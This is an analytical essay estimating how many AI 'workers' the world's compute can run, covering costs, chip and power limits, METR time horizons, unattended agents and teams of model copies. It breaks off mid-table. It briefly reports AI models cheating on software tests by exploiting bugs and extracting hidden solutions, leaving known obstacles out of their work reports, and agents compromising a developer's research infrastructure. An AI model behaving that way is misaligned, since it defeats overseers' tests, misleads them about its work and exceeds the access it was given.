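In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the AI chip fleets he expected by 2027 could match roughly 200 million human researchers working day and night, or 100 million if the owner kept half the chips for experiments. He expected fleets equal to tens of millions of A100s, an older Nvidia AI chip roughly a third as fast as an H100, and assumed that an A100 rented for about a dollar an hour. OpenAI was then charging 3 cents per thousand tokens for a version of GPT-4, so a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens. He took this as each chip's hourly output, which meant the whole fleet could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He then divided that total by 6,000 tokens an hour, assuming that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute.

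The forecast relies on the price per token staying about the same as models improve. Aschenbrenner defended this by noting that GPT-4 cost less in 2024 than the much weaker GPT-3 had at its release. He also noted that an owner can run fewer copies at higher speed, for instance about a million copies at a hundred times human speed. A count of copies is therefore of little use unless their speed is also given.

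In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, repeats his 2024 definition of "powerful AI". Under that definition, the chips used to train the system could run millions of copies of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expected clusters to be large enough for this by about 2027. He then asks the reader to imagine "say, 50 million people", all more capable than any Nobel laureate. Fortune (2026) and other outlets repeated the figure, but Amodei offers it as an illustration and gives no calculation for it. Five million copies at ten times human speed would do as much work as 50 million at human speed.

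### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

Epoch AI tried to estimate how many AI workers one company could already deploy, using the example of OpenAI in about September 2025, when its main model was GPT-5. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips and used 44 percent of them, or about 480,000, to run models. Chips rarely reach full speed when running models, so Epoch AI assumed they ran at 5 to 30 percent of it. This gave about 10^25 FLOP a day, enough for 10 to 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens.

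A second approach, used as a check, starts from traffic. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and software that calls the model directly might add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models were reportedly processing 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day, so the estimate is at least plausible. The comparison is loose because "processing" may include tokens a model reads as well as those it writes.

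Epoch then converted a person's working day into tokens. By one measure, people think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. But this counts a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought, and there is no good reason to expect that.

The number of workers can also be estimated from work the model has actually done. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, gives models software tasks and times people on the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. At that rate, eight hours of work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would be enough for 2.4 to 24 million AI workers.

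Others have made quite different assumptions. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blogger's estimate from early 2026, assumes that an agent writes 100 tokens a second throughout an eight-hour day. The table applies each assumption to the same 19 trillion tokens.

| Assumed pace of work | Tokens in an eight-hour day | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
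| 100 tokens a minute (Aschenbrenner) | 48,000 | 400 million |
| 380 words a minute (Epoch AI) | 240,000 | 80 million |
| 10 tokens a second (Planned Obsolescence) | 290,000 | 66 million |
| 100 tokens a second (*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*) | 2.9 million | 6.6 million |
| GPT-5's use on METR's tasks (Epoch AI) | 0.8 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

Aschenbrenner's 2027 fleet would produce 24 trillion tokens a day, not much more than Epoch thinks OpenAI was producing in 2025. So his count of 100 million researchers is much higher than Epoch's mainly because he assumed far fewer tokens per worker. METR's tasks seem a better guide to how many tokens a worker needs, because they compare AI's finished work with a human's. But they cover only software, and other tasks can need far fewer tokens. GPT-5, for example, can translate a page using many fewer tokens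 than it would take to write out a translator's thoughts.

Epoch combined its two ways of measuring a day's work into a median estimate of 7 million AI workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is more than three times the 2.1 million people who work for the world's largest employer. The estimate compares a full day's tokens with a person's eight hours of work, so it already includes night shifts, and multiplying it by three would count them twice.

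The calculation covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could have done the jobs of 7 million people. Many tasks were beyond GPT-5 however many tokens it used. For example, it could have done as much debugging as 7 million people, but it could not have run a warehouse. As models improve, the same calculation will apply to more kinds of work, though the new kinds may need quite different numbers of tokens.

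### Counting in brains

An older method divides the available compute by the computing power of a human brain instead of counting tokens. A common figure for the brain is 10^15 FLOP a second, or 8.6 × 10^19 a day. At that rate, OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would run about 116,000 brains. Epoch rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. That appears to be a mistake, because its estimate of 7 million is only about 60 times 116,000. A ratio of 500 would imply about 58 million workers, which is closer to the 80 million estimate based on thinking speed.

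Some of the remaining gap arises because the brain method counts 24 hours of brain activity a day, while Epoch's worker works eight. If the brains ran only during working hours, the same compute would cover about 350,000 people, and the gap would shrink to a factor of 20.

The rest probably reflects both the tasks and the brain figure. A brain also sees, balances a body and keeps it breathing, none of which GPT-5 does when it debugs a program. The tasks a model can already do are also likely to be ones that suit it. The brain figure of 10^15 is an estimate that comes largely from Carlsmith (2020). *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* draws on consultations with more than 30 experts and compares several methods. One method estimates how many operations it would take to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. Another takes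 a part that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the physical minimum energy for erasing a bit to set an upper bound.

Carlsmith found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second plausible for matching a human brain. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 would be needed at under 10 percent. At 10^13 per brain, OpenAI's chips could run 11.6 million brains, and at 10^17 only about 1,200. Epoch's 7 million workers correspond to about 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP a second each, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range, so the two methods are broadly consistent.

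Carlsmith asked how much compute would be enough, and a machine that works differently from a brain might need much less. It might also need more in practice, because he assumed ample memory and fast enough connections to it, and these often limit real chips before arithmetic speed does. The brain method is still a useful check on compute estimates for a future AGI that has to do everything a mind can do. For today's models, counting the tokens they use on actual tasks seems better.

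### What a copy costs to run

At GPT-5's price of 10 dollars per million output tokens, each hour-long METR task costs 1 to 10 dollars. Epoch compares this with 50 to 100 dollars for an hour of a software engineer's time. Milkweed's *Compute as People* reaches a similar figure, about 6 dollars per hour of human work, by dividing 80 dollars of model use in METR's study by 13 hours of human work.

Agents cost more to run on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, at about 123 dollars for eight hours, or 15 dollars an hour. Human experts cost about 1,855 dollars for the same time. Each agent wrote half a million tokens but read 29 million, because agents repeatedly reread their own records. Storing text that a model has already processed can remove much of the cost of rereading, but an estimate that counts only the tokens written may still be too low.

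The METR prices are for tasks that the model can complete, but an employer also pays for failed attempts. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average for each success, and the employer must also pay someone to check which attempt worked. At 5 dollars an attempt, the extra attempt adds little, but half an hour of an engineer's time for checking costs more than the model does.

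*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates the monthly price of 160 hours of continuous AI work. Tokens from leading models would cost $690 to $1,440, and a business buying a finished product would pay about $2,950, or $18 an hour. The paper attributes only about $125 of this to chips, buildings and power, and most of the rest to the margins of companies in the supply chain. At that price, an AI worker would cost much less than an American engineer but more than a clerk in most of the world.

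Competition could reduce those margins. But the price might not keep falling if AI could do most thinking work, because buyers would be bidding for a limited number of chips. If half an hour on an H100 could replace an hour of any engineer's work, chip owners could charge close to the engineer's hourly wage for that half hour. Today's prices do not show what an AGI would cost in its first years, because they come from a market in which AI can do only part of the work.

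### All the world's chips

*The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) puts tracked capacity at the equivalent of 21.3 million H100s by the end of 2025, up from 2.5 million in early 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of the world total, published in January 2026, was lower, at 15 million (The Decoder, 2026). Part of the difference may be timing, since chips were selling quickly. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia sold the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5 percent of tracked sales, which implies about 4.5 million from all the tracked makers.

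Three estimates can be converted to workers per chip. Milkweed estimated that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour, so one chip running all day does the work of six people on eight-hour shifts. The blogger's estimate works out to 5.6 people per chip on the same basis. Epoch's estimate of 7 million workers on 480,000 chips works out to nearly 15 per chip.

If all 21.3 million chips ran models that could do the work, they would supply roughly 130 to 310 million AI workers. That is 4 to 9 percent of the 3.6 billion people in employment, or 13 to 31 percent of the world's knowledge workers, whom Milkweed puts at about a billion. But many of the chips train models, rank advertisements or make images. If the world used the same share of its chips to run models as OpenAI does, the total would be 55 to 140 million. Applying Epoch's full interval to every chip gives a far wider range,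 from 18 million AI workers (half a percent of the number of people employed) to 13 billion (nearly four times the number employed).

Milkweed's total was 8 million, or about 1 percent of knowledge workers. It is low mainly because it was based on the stock of Nvidia chips at the end of 2024, equivalent to about 4 million H100s. Milkweed also treated 8 million hours of AI work per hour as equal to 8 million people, though people work only part of the day. With that corrected, the 4 million chips could do the work of 24 million people.

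*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's data, gives a growth rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that rate continued, the world had around 52 million H100 equivalents by September 2026, enough for some 310 to 760 million AI workers if every chip ran suitable models. This extrapolation also assumes that newer models need about as much compute for a day's work as those of 2025.

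Milkweed expected costs to matter more than chips. The price of text at GPT-4's level fell from about 40 dollars per million tokens to 10 cents in less than two years, and a continued tenfold fall each year would take AI from 1 percent of the knowledge workforce in 2025 to all of it in 2027. But that fall was for a fixed level of ability. Employers mostly want the best model because older ones make too many mistakes, and leading models still cost 12 to 25 dollars per million tokens in early 2026. So far, developers seem to have used much of the efficiency gain to make models more capable. The number of cheap AI workers could rise very fast once a model does a given job well enough that nobody needs a better one for it.

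### Electricity and chip making

Electricity supply limits how many AI workers can run at once, and that limit cannot change quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (2026) puts the power draw of all the chips it tracks at more than 10 gigawatts, excluding other data-centre equipment. That is about twice New York City's average consumption. The blogger assumes 10 gigawatts for running language models and 650 watts for each working copy, including cooling. This is enough to run 15.4 million copies at once, which could do the daily work of about 46 million people if they ran around the clock. This estimate is lower than the one based on the number of chips, mainly because the blogger assumes older hardware that does less work per watt.

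At 650 watts per copy, doing the work of a billion knowledge workers would take about 217 gigawatts, which is over twenty times the 10 gigawatts but only about 6 percent of the world's electricity. Matching all 3.6 billion employed people would take around 780 gigawatts, nearly a quarter of the world's supply, and the copies could do only the thinking part of the work. Better chips and models would lower these figures, but new power stations take 2 to 10 years to build, and there is a limit to how much extra money can speed that up.

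The number of AI workers is limited by whether data centres can get a grid connection, more than by the cost of electricity. The blogger puts that cost at about 30 dollars a month per worker, so even doubling the power price would hardly change an employer's decision.

Chip production may limit the number of AI workers sooner. AI processors have to be joined to stacks of very fast memory, a step called advanced packaging, and most of the special plants that do this belong to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The same calculation assumes that the world devotes half its capacity at each stage to AI workers. Packaging would then allow 75 million of them at a time, memory 150 million, the most advanced silicon 450 million, and electricity 2.6 billion. The chip figures imply 118 processors from each wafer (the silicon disc on which makers print chips) that goes through packaging. That is more than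 would fit if the processors were the size of an H100, so the figures make sense only as several years' output. The order of these limits is more believable than the numbers, and it suggests that packaging plants and memory will be the tightest limits for the next few years.

### Whose chips would an AGI run on?

All these totals depend on which chips one counts. OpenAI's 1.1 million H100 equivalents in 2025 were about 7 percent of the world's 15 million, so an AGI that ran only on its maker's chips might supply about 7 percent of the workers that all the world's chips could.

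Some forecasters count only the chips that trained the system. They expect rival developers to keep their chips for themselves, and cloud companies to have already promised much of their capacity to other customers. A government that built an AGI might also refuse to run it on computers it did not control.

Others think most of the world's AI chips would soon be running AGI. If a system could do any job that people do remotely, its owner could earn far more from an hour of chip time than other chip buyers could, and would outbid them. Competition between several developers would raise the price further, but the chips would still end up running AGI. Someone might also steal or leak the model, and then anyone with enough chips could run it. The counterargument is that customers need time to hand over work, and the owner would get the money to bid for chips only as that work arrives.

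The way chips are owned could both help and hinder a developer that wants to run more AI workers. As of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers*, so a developer can expand without building its own data centres. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes most of OpenAI's rentals as long-term contracts, and if other customers have similar ones, a newcomer cannot easily take over their chips. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A developer could get access to most of the chips through deals with these five companies, but several of them build AI themselves and might prefer to keep the chips for their own models.

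The leading developers did not use most of the world's AI compute when Epoch AI looked at this, but their share was growing. The world's stock tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's compute had been rising about fourfold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have had about 4.4 million H100 equivalents by autumn 2026, enough to run around 28 million AI workers on Epoch's original assumptions. A developer's own chips seem the right basis for estimating the number of workers in the first months after it builds an AGI. Over several years, the world total looks more realistic, unless a government keeps the system to itself.

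## What does it change that an AI can work without stopping?

A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an AI that never stops can work 4.2 times as many hours. Hospitals and control rooms already need 4.2 people to keep one desk staffed around the clock, or nearly five after allowing for holidays and illness. People often conflate the longer hours with two other advantages. An AI may get more done in each hour, and it may lose nothing when shifts change or when a colleague goes on leave or retires.

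### Hours, speed and handovers

A count based on tokens per day, such as Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers at OpenAI, already includes the night hours, so multiplying it by 4.2 would count them twice. In such a count, a copy working at human speed 24 hours a day equals three workers. Comparing weeks instead of days multiplies this by 1.4 to account for weekends, giving 4.2. The count also includes speed, since a copy that writes twice as fast counts as twice as many workers.

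Counts of running time need more careful interpretation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of the company's own research staff, found that by mid-August 2026 the staff's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. By October the figure was 5.7 for each researcher, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. That is almost 46 hours a day, so much of it must come from running several agents at once. The count also includes time agents spend on dead ends. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out, such figures measure how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

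AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They write code quickly, often in one go, and look up fewer things. METR gives no exact ratio because it varies with the provider and the setup. If an agent were three times as fast as a person, one copy running all week would do about as much as a dozen people, provided it always had work it could do and never had to wait for a customer to reply.

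An AI does not retire and take its skills with it, as a welder does, but developers withdraw old models. A firm using one then has to move its work to a new model, which may behave differently. METR (2026) could not retest some older models on the larger set of tasks it introduced in January, partly because those models were no longer publicly available.

### How mistakes build up

Long unbroken work is hard because mistakes accumulate. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, every step depends on the one before, and nothing corrects a mistake. Its chance of success falls below 50 percent at step 69 and to about 37 percent (0.99^100) by step 100. At 99.9 percent per step, it would complete all 100 steps about 90 percent of the time.

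This applies only when the steps depend on one another. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes laundry-folding robots that succeeded 99.1 percent of the time. One badly folded shirt does not spoil the next, so a robot that folds a hundred shirts overnight leaves about one to redo. But if an agent makes one mistake in a hundred steps while building a program, the program may not run.

The result changes a great deal when the agent checks its work. The table assumes that the agent gets 99 percent of steps right, catches some of its mistakes, and repeats any step in which it catches one.

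| Mistakes the agent catches | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | under 0.01% |
| Half | 60% | 0.6% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 36% |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 99% | 90% |

An agent that catches nine in ten of its mistakes can work about ten times as long with the same odds of success. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes much of the progress up to that point to AI becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

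The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often false. On METR's tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with that last group. Newer models are still inconsistent on some work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to company figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). An employer who needed such answers every night would still want someone to check them.

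Automatic checks work well for code, which either passes or fails a test, but nobody can write a similar test for whether a business plan is wise. An agent may also pass a test without doing the work. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from summer 2026, than by any other public model it had run in the same standard setup. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

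### Limited context and no lasting learning

A model's context is the text it can take into account at once, including its instructions, the files it has opened and its own earlier steps. By 2026 several leading models accepted about a million tokens. At the rate GPT-5 used tokens on METR's tasks, that is enough for work that would take a person between one and ten hours. When the context fills up, the software around the model replaces older material with a summary, or the agent writes notes to a file and reads them later.

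An agent on a long job therefore goes through something like a change of shift every time this happens, and a detail left out of the summary may matter the next day. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's context-management features, which suggests that good software reduces the loss, though the test's puzzles are far smaller than an office project.

Lasting learning is a separate problem, because running a trained model does not ordinarily change its parameters. After three months, an employee knows which supplier delivers late and which manager wants to be told. An agent has this information only if its instructions or notes contain it. In 2026 agents could keep notes from one session to the next, and developers released new models every few months, but neither is quite the same as a worker getting better at her own job. Notes are probably enough for recording a supplier's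 delays, but they are less useful for skills that no one can put into words.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to measure how long a task an AI can manage. The organisation pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to very slow attempts. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

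Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has an even chance, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve gives an 80 percent chance of success.

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first measurement, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. If the same curve held at higher reliability, GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. This is only a rough illustration. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs reliability closer to 99% than to 50%.

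A time horizon measures task difficulty, but it is easily mistaken for how long an agent can keep running. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in late 2025 that its AI had worked alone for more than 30 hours to build a workplace chat app. At the time, METR's 50% horizons for Anthropic's leading models were about two to five hours.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
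|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | |

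The values up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's larger task set of January 2026 and predate METR's correction of a statistical mistake that March. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and every 89 days for models since 2024. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's time horizon at about 4 hours at 80 percent success.

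METR distrusts values above 16 hours because it can locate a model's limit only if the model fails some tasks, and just five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and relied on estimates for the rest. With so few hard tasks, a handful of results can change the answer a lot. The horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR did not consider any of the values reliable.

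On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published a new measurement, which added much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. However, most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates.

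The growth rate of AI time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

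### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score all of them, that very few carry a penalty for mistakes, and that none involves dealing with other agents. METR acknowledges these limits. It also says that its human completion times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project, so an eight-hour horizon corresponds to less than eight hours of work for an experienced employee. Horizons in other fields have grown at similar rates but from different starting points, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which examined tasks such as computer use and self-driving.

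The November update included tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

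Naam compared METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about agents used in their own offices. The agents succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The office figures probably understate what an agent could do with careful instructions, because researchers who expect to step in may give incomplete ones. They still reflect the conditions an employer would face more closely than METR's results do.

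Running an AI for longer can also bring diminishing returns, because the extra time adds little once the AI has stopped finding improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 test in which METR ran six models on a public contest to train a small language model faster. Human contributors put in roughly 2,500 dollars' worth of work for each 1 percent gain in speed. Each AI could spend up to 10,000 dollars, but the best two gained only about 1 and 1.5 percent. METR estimated that people became better value than the AIs once the budget passed a threshold of at most 3,300 dollars.

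### Leaving agents alone overnight

OpenAI's September study found that over the previous six months, agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some interventions probably took a minute. But if an agent needs an answer at two in the morning when no one is there, it must wait or guess, which makes the extra hours it can work much less useful.

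A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that agents' unaided success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October. On two-to-four-hour tasks, it rose from 23 to 46 percent. Agents succeeded unaided 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, a job well suited to overnight work, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run models. OpenAI cautions that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved.

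Leaving an AI to work overnight can save time even if it succeeds at only 35 percent of its tasks. Suppose a team leaves it forty tasks, each of which would take a person six hours, and it finishes fourteen. That saves 84 hours of work, before checking. Checking all forty takes 20 hours at half an hour per task, but 80 hours at two hours per task, which uses up almost all the time saved. Overnight work therefore suits tasks that people can check quickly, and checking is quicker when the AI reports honestly what went wrong. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, are slightly worse at this than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's safety document for them, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

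Some mistakes an AI makes overnight have to be dealt with before morning. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. An agent with permission to send payments or delete files could do a great deal of damage overnight if nobody were watching, so an employer would have to restrict what it can do or pay someone to watch it. One person might watch many agents. By mid-October more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers were running at least 16 at once, though they could choose when to do so and which tasks to give them.

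## Can many AI copies work together like a large organisation?

A large company can produce things that its employees could not produce alone, because they divide the work, specialise and share what they know. It also spends a great deal on managers, meetings and checking. Teams of AI copies need some of the same arrangements. They have several advantages over a human workforce, but the copies tend to make the same mistakes as each other, which limits how much they can correct one another.

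### What copies can do that people cannot

Every copy starts with all the skills of the stored model. A firm can also duplicate a copy partway through a job. If one copy has spent an hour reading a company's contracts, the firm can start fifty more with the same text already in their context and give each a different question. When there are no more questions, the firm can shut down the copies and stop paying for them. If the developer improves the model, every copy can switch to the new version at the same time.

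Copies can also exchange complete records of everything they read, wrote and did, whereas a person leaving a project usually hands over a few pages of notes. But reading a full record uses tokens and takes up context, so agents often pass on summaries instead.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, considers shared learning one of the main advantages of digital systems over brains. In 2023 he compared it to 10,000 people who all knew something as soon as one of them learned it. In training, thousands of copies can each work through different text and calculate how to change every parameter to reduce errors. The computer averages these changes and applies the result to every copy, so they all stay identical. Each step has the same effect as one copy working through all the text, but takes much less time. Each additional copy helps less, because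 the changes the copies calculate increasingly repeat one another.

People cannot learn by copying changes to each other's connections, as copies of an AI model can, because no two brains are connected in the same way. A change that helps one brain would make no sense in another, so people have to use language instead. Hinton estimates that a typical sentence carries about a hundred bits, while the changes shared between copies of a large model consist of billions of numbers.

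Developers already train models like this. But the copies that customers use do not ordinarily learn as they work, so one copy's findings reach the others only through shared notes or a later round of training. Hinton's comparison therefore fits training better than it fits a company's agents in 2026.

In the 2010 paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman described how an owner could use copying to keep emulated human minds loyal. The owner could test one emulation thoroughly, save it when it was skilled and loyal, run many copies from that saved state, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its aims drifted. Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members would each accept deletion to further the group's aims. Human organisations spend heavily on getting people to serve the organisation's interests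 rather than their own, and a superorganism would avoid much of that cost.

Nobody can emulate a human mind yet, but firms can already restart an AI agent from a saved state. Each restart erases what the agent learned on the job, unless the agent recorded it. If training has given the model aims its owner does not want, every copy will have them.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company in which every worker and manager is an AGI. The essay is speculation, and he is only "25% sure" that it roughly describes how such firms would work. The imagined firm would copy teams that have worked well together and put the copies on a thousand projects at once. At a company like Google, copies of the chief executive would replace all 30,000 middle managers. A central model would send out specialised copies and later absorb what they had learned,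 and the models would communicate through their internal numerical states instead of words. A successful firm could also duplicate itself, which human companies do badly because so much of their knowledge is in their employees' heads.

Dwarkesh expects that a firm of AI copies will still need profits and losses to show whether its plans work, and he thinks outside shareholders would find it even harder than they do today to make sure the firm served their interests. Copying a team of AIs is already possible, but merging what thousands of copies have learned is more doubtful, because training a model on new material can damage its existing skills.

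### Links between workers and work done in sequence

If each of n workers may need to talk to every other, there are n(n−1)/2 links between them. Ten workers have 45 links, a hundred have 4,950 and a thousand have 499,500. Fred Brooks, who managed large software projects at IBM, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why adding people to a late project makes it later.

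Organisations avoid most of these links by having people report to managers. A thousand people in a strict hierarchy need only 999 links. But managers pass on summaries, which leave things out, and work stops while people wait for a manager's decision. AI copies send messages much faster than people, so each link takes less time, but adding copies still adds links. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares this with the growth of firms, which benefit from size only up to a point and then suffer from it. It recommends judging an extra agent by how much it improves performance relative to the resources it uses.

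Some work also has to happen in order. If s is the share of a job that must happen in sequence, and n copies can divide the rest perfectly, they finish the job faster than one copy by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Under Amdahl's law, the share of a task that must be done in sequence limits how much extra copies can speed it up. If that share is a tenth, a thousand copies are only 9.9 times as fast as one, and no number of copies can be more than ten times as fast. Anthropic reached this limit when human review of AI-written code became its slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

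### Copies that make the same mistakes

Suppose a firm asks n copies to estimate what a project will cost and takes the average. If their errors are independent, they tend to cancel out, and the variance of the average (a measure of how widely it scatters) is 1/n of the variance of a single estimate. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance falls only to (1 + (n−1)r)/n of a single estimate's. The n estimates are therefore worth as much as

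n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1,000 divided by 100.9, or about 10.

| Copies asked | Worth at r = 0.01 | Worth at r = 0.1 | Worth at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If the copies' opinions have a correlation of 0.1, the first 100 copies are equivalent to 9.2 independent opinions, and the next 900 add less than one more. The formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with the correlation r in place of the share of work that must be done in sequence, so no number of copies can be equivalent to more than 1/r independent opinions.

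The figure of 0.1 is only illustrative and may be too low for copies of one model. When GPT-5 repeatedly attempted some of METR's longer tasks, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If "mixed" means succeeding half the time, the correlation between two attempts at the same task is about two thirds. At that correlation, no number of attempts would be worth more than one and a half independent ones. Some of the correlation arises because certain tasks are harder for everyone, which would make people's results correlate too.

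This limit applies when copies answer the same question or check one another. A thousand copies translating different documents can do a thousand times the work of one copy. But if the model misreads a legal phrase, it will probably misread it in every document, whereas a thousand human translators would make different mistakes. If someone notices the problem, the developer may be able to correct it in all the copies at once. A firm can make errors less correlated by using models from different developers or giving the checkers different information. It can also test the work against something outside the model, for example by running a program to see whether it works.

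### When teams of agents beat a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of up to four agents with single agents on six sets of tasks. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, task set and team design. Teams and single agents had the same tools and instructions, and about the same total budget of steps.

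The study tested four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents never communicated, and a final step simply joined their answers. Centralised teams had a lead agent that assigned and checked the work. In decentralised teams, the agents debated with each other, and hybrid teams combined a lead agent with some direct discussion. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's score.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
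|---|---|---|---|
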